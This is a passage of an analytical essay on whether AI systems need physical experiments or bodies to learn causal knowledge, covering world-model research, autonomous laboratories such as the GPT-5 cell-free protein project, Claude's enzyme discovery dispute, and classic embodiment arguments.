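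These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Chinchilla is far weaker than current models and the simulated worlds were tiny. They established that a model can learn from recordings how to experiment, but they don't show how well current models do it. The robot tests of GPT-6 Astra don't show this either, because they measured whether the model finished its tasks, not whether it had worked out what caused what.

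#### Why people acted

A recorded action can mislead a viewer who doesn't know the reason for it. In cooking videos, people put on oven gloves and then pick up a hot dish. They wear the gloves because they know the dish is hot, which the camera can't record. A system that learned only the pattern might expect that putting on gloves would make its next dish hot.

Like the coin in the coin kitchen, the hidden heat affects both the decision to wear gloves and the temperature the viewer later learns. A scientist avoids this confounding by choosing at random who gets a treatment. Most people in videos don't act at random, so even a million hours of video is not equivalent to that many hours of experiments. Explanations can help by supplying the missing cause, as when a narrator says "careful, this has been in the oven." Lampinen and colleagues found that training networks to predict explanations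 led them to pick out the relevant property of an object even when the training examples couldn't separate it from the others.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, shows how much a robot can get from each kind of recording. Engineers call it a world model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use this term for several things, including video generators, learned simulators and models that predict the effects of actions. The important difference here is whether the model takes an action as an input. A model that predicts the next frame from earlier frames alone relies on association. If it also receives the robot's next movement, it can predict the effect of that intervention, provided that hidden reasons for past movements haven't distorted its training data.

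V-JEPA 2 went through both stages. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict a compressed description of what was missing rather than every pixel. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions from this stage don't directly account for the effects of an agent's actions.

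They then froze that part of the model and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. At each moment, the network received the image, the gripper's position and the gripper's next movement, and it learned to predict the description of the next image. Some recordings showed failures, but the researchers didn't tell the network which ones. They used about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video.

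To use the model, the researchers gave it a picture of the desired result. The program tried hundreds of movements in the model, refined the promising ones over ten rounds, and chose the one whose predicted outcome was most like the picture. The robot made that movement, the camera took a new image, and the process started again. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate over a million recorded movements. Each figure is the average of ten trials in each laboratory.

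| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot training | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

A robot can evidently do simple things in a new place without practising there, using other robots' recorded movements. This counts against any version of the test claim that requires each system to do all its own experiments. But the robot data was still needed alongside the video, and more video wasn't enough to improve the results. Nvidia's Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video before the researchers adapted it with the same robot recordings, yet in one laboratory it never managed to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. Its slow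 planning, which took four minutes per movement, may have contributed.

The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 pick things up and put them elsewhere by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well. These results are from 2025, and newer robot models such as Z-sight also learn from both kinds of recording.

### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

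In two theorems, Google DeepMind researchers assume that an agent already does well and derive what it must know.

#### Coping with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent can make good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment, a causal model of that environment can be recovered from its decisions.

Suppose an agent that can't see the kitchen bets on whether the fan is running. A winning bet pays £1 on "running" and £1.50 on "stopped". Someone fixes the light to on and tells the agent. In the switch kitchen, the best bet is "running", which is sure to win. In the coin kitchen, the best bet is "stopped", which pays 75p on average, compared with 50p for "running".

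Now suppose the person fixes the light to on with probability *q* and to off otherwise. In the switch kitchen, a good agent changes its bet from "stopped" to "running" when *q* passes 0.6. In the coin kitchen, it always bets on "stopped". Anyone who sees only the bets can work out which kitchen the agent is in. The proof applies the same idea to larger environments. An observer can find the mixtures of changes at which the agent's decision flips, and use them to reconstruct how all the variables that affect the agent's score influence one another. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

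The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, though it is told what has changed. Its decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers a bet but not a robot's movements. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that do affect their environment, but they don't prove it. The proof also applies only to almost all environments.

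They also point out that rewarding an agent for robustness doesn't guarantee that it becomes robust. If the training data fit several causal models, as the shelf camera's footage does, no training method can reliably pick the right one without further assumptions.

#### Achieving many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act step by step and can pursue many different goals. Here a world model is an estimate of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as finding the kettle, filling it and then switching it on, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then somebody who knows only which action the agent takes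 for each goal can estimate every *P* = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose a lamp switch works 90% of the time and the agent has δ = 0.1. The estimate is within 14 percentage points of the true rate if the agent can handle 11 subgoals in a row, within 4.5 points if it can handle 101, and within 1.4 points if it can handle 1,001.

The observer again forces a choice by setting a goal with two alternatives, that the switch works at most *k* times in the next 100 presses or that it works more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A capable agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 90 and "at most *k*" when *k* is well above 90, so the observer can tell how reliable the switch is from the value of *k* at which the agent's choice changes.

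This proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, the agent sees the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other. It doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tried the method on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even though the agents failed completely at some goals, and the theorem assumes they don't.

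*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions by covering agents that choose partly at random and environments that the agent sees only in part. An agent that randomises therefore still needs a world model, although an observer can extract only a less accurate version of it.

### What the theorems leave open about bodies

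Neither theorem mentions a body. The actions in the second could be motor commands, moves in a board game, or commands to a database. A general agent for running an online shop has to encode what its commands do to the shop, but it need not encode anything about kettles. The theorem does imply that a system with more actions must know more to use them well. In a world with 20 states, each extra action adds 400 probabilities to the model, one for each pair of starting and resulting states.

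The theorems show what information an agent's behaviour contains, but not where the agent's knowledge has to come from. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with a correct causal model has what it needs to make good decisions after a change, whether it learned the model by pushing things around, read it in a manual or received it from an engineer.

Even an agent that achieves every goal perfectly may not know what causes what among things that change together. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can plan using the probabilities of joint outcomes, such as "light on and fan running", without knowing whether the light makes the fan run. It needs that knowledge when something outside its usual control changes, such as when somebody rewires the light. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

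The assumptions also fit the physical world poorly. A robot that breaks a glass can't return to the state in which the glass was whole, so not every state can be reached from every other. Richens and colleagues suggest that where an agent can't learn an accurate model in advance, it will have to keep learning as it acts, at a pace limited by how fast it can interact with its environment. This comes closest to an argument for physical action, but it appears in their discussion and isn't part of the theorem. It also doesn't specify who or what performs the action.

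### When a recording is enough

A recorded intervention can replace a new one if it meets three conditions. First, someone has changed the relevant variable and recorded the result. Second, the learner can tell why they changed it, or has reason to think the choice didn't depend on anything hidden that also affected the result. Third, the same causes operate in the new case. Many everyday facts meet these conditions. For example, a robot doesn't need to drop a glass on a stone floor to learn what happens, because people have often done it and written about the result.

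Facts about a particular place often can't be learned from recordings made elsewhere. For example, a hob with four knobs and four rings allows 24 ways of matching them. General knowledge about hobs makes some of these more likely, and a label may settle the matter if it hasn't worn off. Turning three of the knobs, one at a time, identifies all four matches. A film of somebody cooking on the same hob might work as well, but a film of a different hob might not.

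Existing records can't show how a new material or machine responds to an intervention that nobody has made. Old records can also become unreliable, as when a repair changes how a machine responds. When records conflict, a system may need a new test to find out which of them applies. A well-tested theory can predict the result of an untried intervention, so not every open question needs an experiment. But a test becomes more useful as the prediction depends more on unmeasured details, such as how a worn gripper slides on a wet plate.

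Software agents can also intervene. A program can change one line of code, run it again and see whether the error disappears, or show two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors. Ma and Narayanan argue that understanding causes requires interaction, but that the interaction can be digital. The mathematics supports the second point, because do(*X*) means the same for a database entry as for a light switch. Their further claim that a program without interaction couldn't generalise beyond its training seems too strong, because a system can learn about causes from records of interventions. But a system that learns what happens when a program changes a file still hasn't learned what a particular kitchen's light switch does.

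An agent can test a variable's effect only if it can set that variable and sense the result. A software agent connected to the light and a camera could find out whether it is in the switch kitchen. It could not distinguish the coin kitchen from the one where the fan powers the light, because it has no control over the fan. It could ask somebody to start the fan by hand, but relying on people works less well for a long series of experiments in which each step depends on precise measurements from the last. This is one reason to connect AI systems to laboratory equipment.

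## AI systems that run physical experiments

An automated laboratory lets software set physical variables and measure what happens, often thousands of times. An AI system or a scientist proposes a hypothesis, for example that a cheap buffer would raise the yield of a reaction, and chooses an experiment that could prove it wrong, such as a set of mixtures that differ only in the amount of buffer. Robots or people carry out the experiment, instruments measure the result, and the system or scientist updates the hypothesis before starting again.

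Researchers call a laboratory "autonomous" whether software does all five steps or only two or three. The steps an AI system performed determine what it has checked for itself.

### Adam, Coscientist and A-Lab

In 2009 Ross King and colleagues presented Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast. Its software started from a human-built model of yeast metabolism. It guessed which genes were responsible for certain enzymes, then selected yeast strains that lacked those genes and chose nutrients to grow them on. Robots measured the growth, and the software used the measurements to test each guess. People supplied the materials and confirmed the conclusions with their own experiments. Adam took part in all five steps, but only for this one kind of question.

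Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues built around the language model GPT-4 in 2023, could plan more varied work. It searched the web for information about two reactions that join carbon atoms, calculated the quantities and wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. People still moved plates between instruments. Chemists already knew that both reactions work, so the experiment tested whether the model could operate the equipment, not whether it could discover anything.

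In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues claimed that A-Lab, their laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made new materials. They reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions of stable materials. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated powders, and an instrument recorded how each product scattered X-rays. Another program compared this pattern with the one expected for the target. If too little of the target had formed, the software tried a different recipe.

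Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and co-workers re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had made no new materials. The predictions assumed that each kind of atom has its own places in the crystal, but in many real materials two metals share the same places at random. The critics argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. The ordered and disordered versions can scatter X-rays in nearly the same way, so a program that considers only the ordered version may wrongly report a match. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could analyse the samples more carefully.

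The disagreement about A-Lab is over what its measurements meant, not whether its robots ran real experiments. Running physical experiments lets an AI system test a claim, but the results can still mislead if the software never considers the correct explanation.

### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have given a much more detailed account of a language model at work in a laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. GPT-5's task was to make protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria (the lysate) instead of living cells. The reaction mixture combines lysate with a DNA template that specifies the protein, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test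 protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from its brightness.

The best mixture from the GPT-5 project cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published mixture, reported by Olsen and co-workers in 2025.

| Step | GPT-5 | Robots and other software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Explained trends and suggested new ingredients | | Set the goal |
| Choose | Specified the mixtures on each plate | Rejected designs the laboratory couldn't carry out | Fixed the plate layout and bought suggested ingredients |
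| Carry out | | Dispensed liquids and kept the plates warm | Wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded materials |
| Measure | | Measured brightness and calculated yields | Retested the best mixtures in tubes |
| Update | Analysed results and designed the next round | Returned the data | Improved the lysate, the DNA template and the stock solutions |

In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. Each plate could hold four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures for the six rounds, but in the paper that total covers over 580 plates.

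GPT-5 designed the first round without any example mixtures or earlier results. It noted in its notebook entries that yields from identical copies of a mixture varied by more than 40% of the average. Ginkgo's staff then diluted some stock solutions so the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others to stop ingredients from precipitating. Typical variation fell to 17%.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. On one, a unit conversion mistake left the wells with only glucose and ribose, and they produced no protein. The error rate was low partly because software checked the designs. The researchers had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the checks.

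GPT-5 could test only what the laboratory was able to mix. It suggested several enzymes that might regenerate expensive ingredients, but most weren't commercially available, so the researchers left those out.

### Where the savings came from

The $422 figure comes from retesting the best mixtures in hand-filled 2-millilitre tubes, the kind Olsen's group had used. In these tubes, the cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre, compared with 2.39 for Olsen's. In the small wells of the robots' plates, it yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the roughly 0.25 that Olsen's mixture gives in such wells. Another new mixture did well in both, costing $430 per gram in tubes and yielding 0.72 grams per litre in wells, though with large variation between replicates.

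The cost per gram fell partly because the mixture became cheaper and partly because it yielded more. A litre of Olsen's mixture costs $1,676, and a litre of the new one costs about $1,283 (3.04 grams per litre × $422 per gram). At Olsen's yield, the cheaper mixture would have cost about $537 per gram. The higher yield accounts for the rest of the drop, from $537 to $422.

Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture, so getting all the other ingredients free would account for less than $168 of the $393 saved per litre. More than half of the saving must therefore come from using less lysate and DNA. The standard plate procedure fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 can't take much credit for that part. But it did find combinations of the other ingredients that gave a higher yield despite the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA.

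Even the higher yield has several possible causes. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and Olsen's paper, just after they had improved the lysate and the DNA template. No round changed only one of these. But GPT-5 had suggested ribose, potassium phosphate and other ingredients important to Olsen's result before it saw Olsen's paper.

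In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) cautions against crediting AI alone with the gain. A stricter test would give the same 480 plates to a conventional search program or to a team of biochemists. Without that comparison, the project shows that a language model can run a long series of useful experiments with people's help, but not that it chooses experiments better than either alternative. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so current models may do better.

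GPT-5's explanations also need testing. It concluded that spermidine, a cheap additive, increases yield, because in the last round mixtures with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 also chose the other ingredients, so the mixtures with spermidine may have been better in other ways. Plates on which only the amount of spermidine varied would show whether it made the difference. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they require further experiments.

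The researchers also tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins. They detected nine, and six had yields high enough to see on a standard laboratory gel. The mixture is therefore useful beyond the test protein, but some proteins would need their own round of optimisation.

### Who discovered the jumbo phage enzymes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in a search, while people did the laboratory work. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA and are widely used in biotechnology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that the model needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

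Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, had Claude agents search 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent found evenly spaced repeats near a reverse transcriptase gene in the raw DNA of a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria. The repeats resembled those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new systems array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs.

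The first physical evidence came from an existing experiment. In 2022, researchers who weren't studying ARTs had recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by such a virus. Their data showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. Testing whether the repeats also do this outside an infection required a new experiment. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* and again found small RNA molecules, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNA molecules.

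People carried out all the experiments in the Anthropic project in which Claude spotted a new enzyme system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment in future. So far, the project is evidence that AI can find promising hypotheses in data, but not that it can test them physically.

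#### The Copenhagen group's earlier work

A 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described the enzyme and the non-coding DNA beside it in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic's claim to novelty therefore depends on the repeats and their connection with a neighbouring gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had found those too, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times. He says he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same 2022 recording. The group hasn't published this work, but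 Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, says he has discussed the systems with Mestre for years, and the reporters saw messages and figures documenting the research. The systems were thus probably new to the published literature but not to everyone in the field.

It is harder to tell whether Claude found them independently. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for his work. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he says he can't be sure. Anthropic replies that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them.

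Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence for independent discovery. In the session records, the agent examines the DNA and recognises the repeats, and the researchers linked this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. So the agent probably noticed the pattern in the data it was reading. But earlier exposure could still have made it more likely to look there or to consider the pattern important.

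Coincidence is also plausible, because many groups search the same databases. Amodei says a team at Stanford independently described a comparable but distinct system, and Mestre concedes that coincidences happen. Anthropic could publish the exact prompts and let outsiders search its training data for Mestre's drafts. It could also repeat the database search with a model trained before Mestre shared his work. If the older model succeeded, that would show the drafts weren't necessary, but a failure would prove little because the model might just be less capable.

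### What a simulation leaves out

An AI system can use simulations to check some physical facts without acting physically, but simulations can't replace every experiment. A simulation works out the consequences of the equations and measurements that people have put into it, so it can't reveal a cause that its model leaves out. Its results can still be surprising, and they can be reliable where the equations are well established. Astronomers, for example, can calculate when an eclipse will happen.

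In the GPT-5 project, the cheapest mixture yielded about ten times as much protein in tubes as in the robots' small wells. The researchers think this is because more oxygen reaches the liquid in the tubes. A simulation that included only the ingredients would have predicted the same yield in both. Engineers can add oxygen to the simulation, but only after someone learns from real mixtures that it matters. The precipitating stock solutions are a similar case.

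Protein design gives a rough measure of how far computer predictions fall short. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested binders that Claude models had designed. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic calls a success rate of 10 to 15% typical. Almost three quarters of the designs still failed in the laboratory, although they had seemed worth making on a computer.

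For one target, a protein called RBX1, 40% of one Claude model's designs worked. Human entrants in an earlier competition managed 3.7%, according to Anthropic figures reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Because the humans competed earlier and not directly against Claude, the gap may partly reflect better design software. Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company, argues that progress will need general models, specialised design tools and automated laboratories working together. It benefits if others agree, but the designs' failure rate supports its view that laboratories remain necessary.

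A mathematical proof needs no physical experiment because it contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A person or a computer program can check that each step follows from the previous ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* says that computation alone can verify ideas in mathematics and physics, but not in biology. In physics, this is true only of derivations. Computation can confirm that a theory implies a certain magnetic field, but somebody has to measure a magnet to find out whether the theory is right.

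An AI system confined to a computer could establish new mathematics as fast as it could find and check proofs, but there can still be questions about who found them. According to the Irish Times, when OpenAI's researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical puzzle, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work on the same puzzle.

### How much faster reasoning can help

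In biology, even a system that reasoned instantly would have to wait for its experiments. Let *p* be the share of a research cycle that consists of physical work and waiting, and suppose that reasoning becomes *k* times faster. The physical part takes as long as before, and the rest shrinks to (1 − *p*)/*k* of the original cycle. The whole cycle therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / [*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*].

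Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors. As *k* grows without limit, the factor approaches 1/*p*.

Most plates in the GPT-5 project spent 20 hours in an incubator. If designing the mixtures and analysing the results took another five hours, incubation would take up 80% of the 25-hour cycle. Reasoning ten times faster would cut the cycle to 20.5 hours, and even instant reasoning would cut it only to 20 hours, making the cycle 1.25 times as fast.

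| Physical share of the cycle | Speed-up if reasoning is 10 times faster | Speed-up if reasoning takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

As AI shortens the reasoning in an experiment, physical steps take up a larger share of the total time, so each further improvement in reasoning speed helps less. In tests that eWeek describes, Claude Opus 5 interpreted raw data from two kinds of chemical instrument in 23 and 19 minutes. If an experimental cycle includes a day of incubation, reducing those minutes to zero would barely shorten the cycle.

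The GPT-5 project ran six rounds in six months, or about 30 days per round, and the last three rounds took about 20 days each. Incubation wasn't the main reason it took this long. Much of the time outside incubation was probably spent buying ingredients, preparing lysate, correcting stock solutions and passing dozens of plates through shared equipment. Better organisation and more robots could shorten these delays, but faster reasoning alone would not.

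### Parallel experiments and better choices

The 1.25 limit applies to one cycle, but the length of a research project also depends on how many cycles it needs. Running many experiments at once can reduce that number. Incubating the project's 29,527 mixtures one after another, for 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years.

Running experiments in parallel can take fewer rounds but more tests, because experiments in the same round cannot use each other's results. Suppose a reaction stops working above a certain temperature, and the limit could be at any of 1,000 equally spaced points. A researcher who tests one temperature at a time can halve the range with each test and find the limit in ten tests. A researcher who runs nine tests at once can divide the range into ten parts each round and find the limit in three rounds, using 27 tests.

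| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at 20 hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 200 hours |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 60 hours |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 20 hours |

The fastest plan uses about 100 times as many tests as the plan with the fewest. That may be affordable when each test uses a 20-microlitre drop, but not when each requires an aircraft prototype. The fastest plan also works only if the researcher already knows that temperature is the variable to test. When the first result determines what to test next, the experiments have to be run one after another.

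The other way to need fewer cycles is to choose better experiments. If physical waiting takes up 80% of a project, reasoning that takes no time makes the project 1.25 times faster. If that reasoning also halves the number of cycles, the project becomes 2.5 times faster. A project that would have taken six such cycles could become at most 7.5 times faster, because even a correct first guess has to be tested once. A system that reasons quickly may therefore gain more by spending longer choosing each experiment than by starting it sooner.

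Evidence that AI chooses experiments well is limited. At Claude's success rate on binders, a laboratory must test about four designs for each one that works, compared with seven to ten at the typical rate. But laboratories test many designs side by side, so this saves more money than time. In the first three rounds of the GPT-5 project, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored the proposed plates. Some of the best mixtures came from high-scoring plates and others from low-scoring ones, so the scores weren't obviously useful for picking experiments.

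Researchers can sometimes shorten the physical step itself. When the usual incubators weren't available, Ginkgo shook some plates for 6 hours instead of leaving them still for 20. Other waits are much harder to avoid. A trial of whether a drug prevents a disease over ten years takes ten years, unless doctors can measure an early sign that predicts who will fall ill. To show that the sign is reliable, researchers have to follow patients until they see who falls ill, or find records and stored samples from people whose outcomes are already known.

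## Whether intelligence has to be learned through a body

A child learns what "hot" means partly by touching things, whereas a language model learns it from sentences about heat. According to the learning claim, a system can acquire general intelligence only through a body, so no quantity of text would be enough. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. General intelligence needs meaning: a system's symbols have to be about something for the system itself, and not only for the people who read them.
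2. Meaning needs grounding: the symbols have to be linked to what they stand for.
3. Grounding needs bodily contact with the world.

If all three premises are true, a system that has never had a body can't be generally intelligent. A functionalist can reject the first premise by saying that a system that does every task well is intelligent, whether or not its symbols mean anything to it. But most of the dispute is about the third, because cameras, software and perhaps even text can also connect symbols to things.

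Copying complicates the argument for machines. Suppose a robot becomes intelligent by handling objects for years, and engineers then copy its neural network onto a server without sensors or motors. The copy would answer typed questions just as the original does. The premises could therefore show at most that a body had to be involved somewhere in producing what a system knows. Language models may already meet that condition, since people with bodies wrote most of the text they learn from.

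### Brooks, Harnad and Dreyfus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought the same problem applies to programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and that their symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

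Harnad's solution was to ground a small set of words in the ability to recognise things from sensory input, and to define other words using those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight. Harnad had in mind a robot that interacts with the things its words refer to. But his example requires only a system that can see, and only some of the system's words need direct contact with the world. His argument that meaning needs grounding is good, but his case for needing a body to provide that grounding is much weaker.

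In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the stronger physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and actuators. He used the title to object to treating games like chess as the mark of intelligence, since elephants are intelligent without playing them. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices by reacting to what it sensed, without first constructing a detailed model of the building. Such robots were good evidence that reacting to the surroundings can replace a lot of planning. But they couldn't show that every other approach to intelligence fails, and systems trained on text can now discuss a novel or prove a theorem.

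The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand the world through skills and needs that come from having a body. What counts as a chair, for example, depends on how human bodies bend and tire, so a programmer could never finish listing the features of chairs. This was a serious objection to programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks don't need such a list, but Dreyfus later argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body. This later claim now looks doubtful. A model trained on text and pictures can identify which objects in a photograph a person could sit on, because human bodies affect what people write about and photograph.

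### Recent defenders

The claim that intelligence has to be learned through a body still has support, especially among neuroscientists. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2025 workshop about what neuroscience and AI can learn from each other. It hypothesises that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. Its reasons are that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that complex behaviour in animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with human behaviour.

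However, they use "embodied" more broadly than most people would. Their definition covers physical, biological and simulated systems, as long as the system acts autonomously, exchanges feedback with an environment through sensors and actuators, and keeps its identity over time. An agent with a simulated body in a simulated kitchen would qualify. Their hypothesis therefore doesn't require contact with the physical world, and is closer to Ma and Narayanan's position than it first appears. Ma and Narayanan's imagined internet agent also acts on its surroundings, receives feedback and keeps a memory, but it lacks a body of a particular shape, subject to something like physics.

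Fellous and colleagues also suggest that embodiment may be the step from *simulated* general intelligence, which language models may already show, to *actual* general intelligence. They don't name a task on which the two would perform differently, so it is hard to see what experiment could support the suggestion.

In a personal statement, the neuroscientist Joe Paton, a workshop participant, asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" without ever having grasped anything. His question does not distinguish between knowing how to grasp, knowing what grasping feels like and knowing what the word means. A person born without hands may lack the first two but can still follow a story in which somebody grasps a rope. In another participant's statement, the computer scientist Yiannis Aloimonos points out that the brain's motor and visual areas become active when people understand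 language. That fits the view that human meaning depends on the body, but the activity could also be a by-product of understanding a sentence.

The roboticist Chiara Bartolozzi expects that treating intelligence as embodied and directed at action could lead to systems that need less data and computing. Researchers can test this by comparing how much data and computing different systems use. It could be true even if intelligence can be learned without a body.

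Bakshi (2026) writes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that vision-language-action models invert the order of human development. Children handle cups before they learn the word "cup", while these models learn concepts from internet text and pictures before they learn to control a body. Bakshi argues that this leaves a robot's concepts dependent on language even after it has practised with real objects. The description is accurate, but a different order needn't give a worse result. For example, adults often learn about a tool from its instructions before they pick it up.

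Bakshi also relays a newer objection from Harnad, that adding pictures to a language model only replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image one, because the model encodes the images statistically too. If encoding were the problem, human vision would have it as well, since the retina, as Fellous and colleagues note, does a lot of processing before anything reaches the brain. It matters more whether the object itself causes the signal. A cup in front of a camera causes the image, so removing the cup changes it. A live camera gives a model this kind of link to the current scene, while a stored photograph has one only to a past scene.

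Bakshi concludes that the evidence doesn't rule out general intelligence in a system without a body, but argues that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. This position is somewhat at odds with Bakshi's own list of constraints on general intelligence, which are meant to be things that any general intelligence requires, because the list includes embodiment.

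### Two kittens on a carousel

In the best-known experiment on learning through movement, published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs on a small carousel in a lit room. One kitten walked around in a harness linked to a basket that carried the other, so the basket moved whenever the first kitten did. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

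The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden in the basket showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the basket had made the second group timid. They covered one eye at a time, so that a kitten saw with one eye while walking and with the other while riding. The same kitten later passed the cliff test when it used the first eye and failed when it used the second. General timidity can't explain that result, because it would have affected both eyes.

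Held's group found something similar in people. Volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, while those pushed in a wheelchair didn't. But several other laboratories found that people could adapt when somebody else moved them, and some found that people could adapt without any movement.

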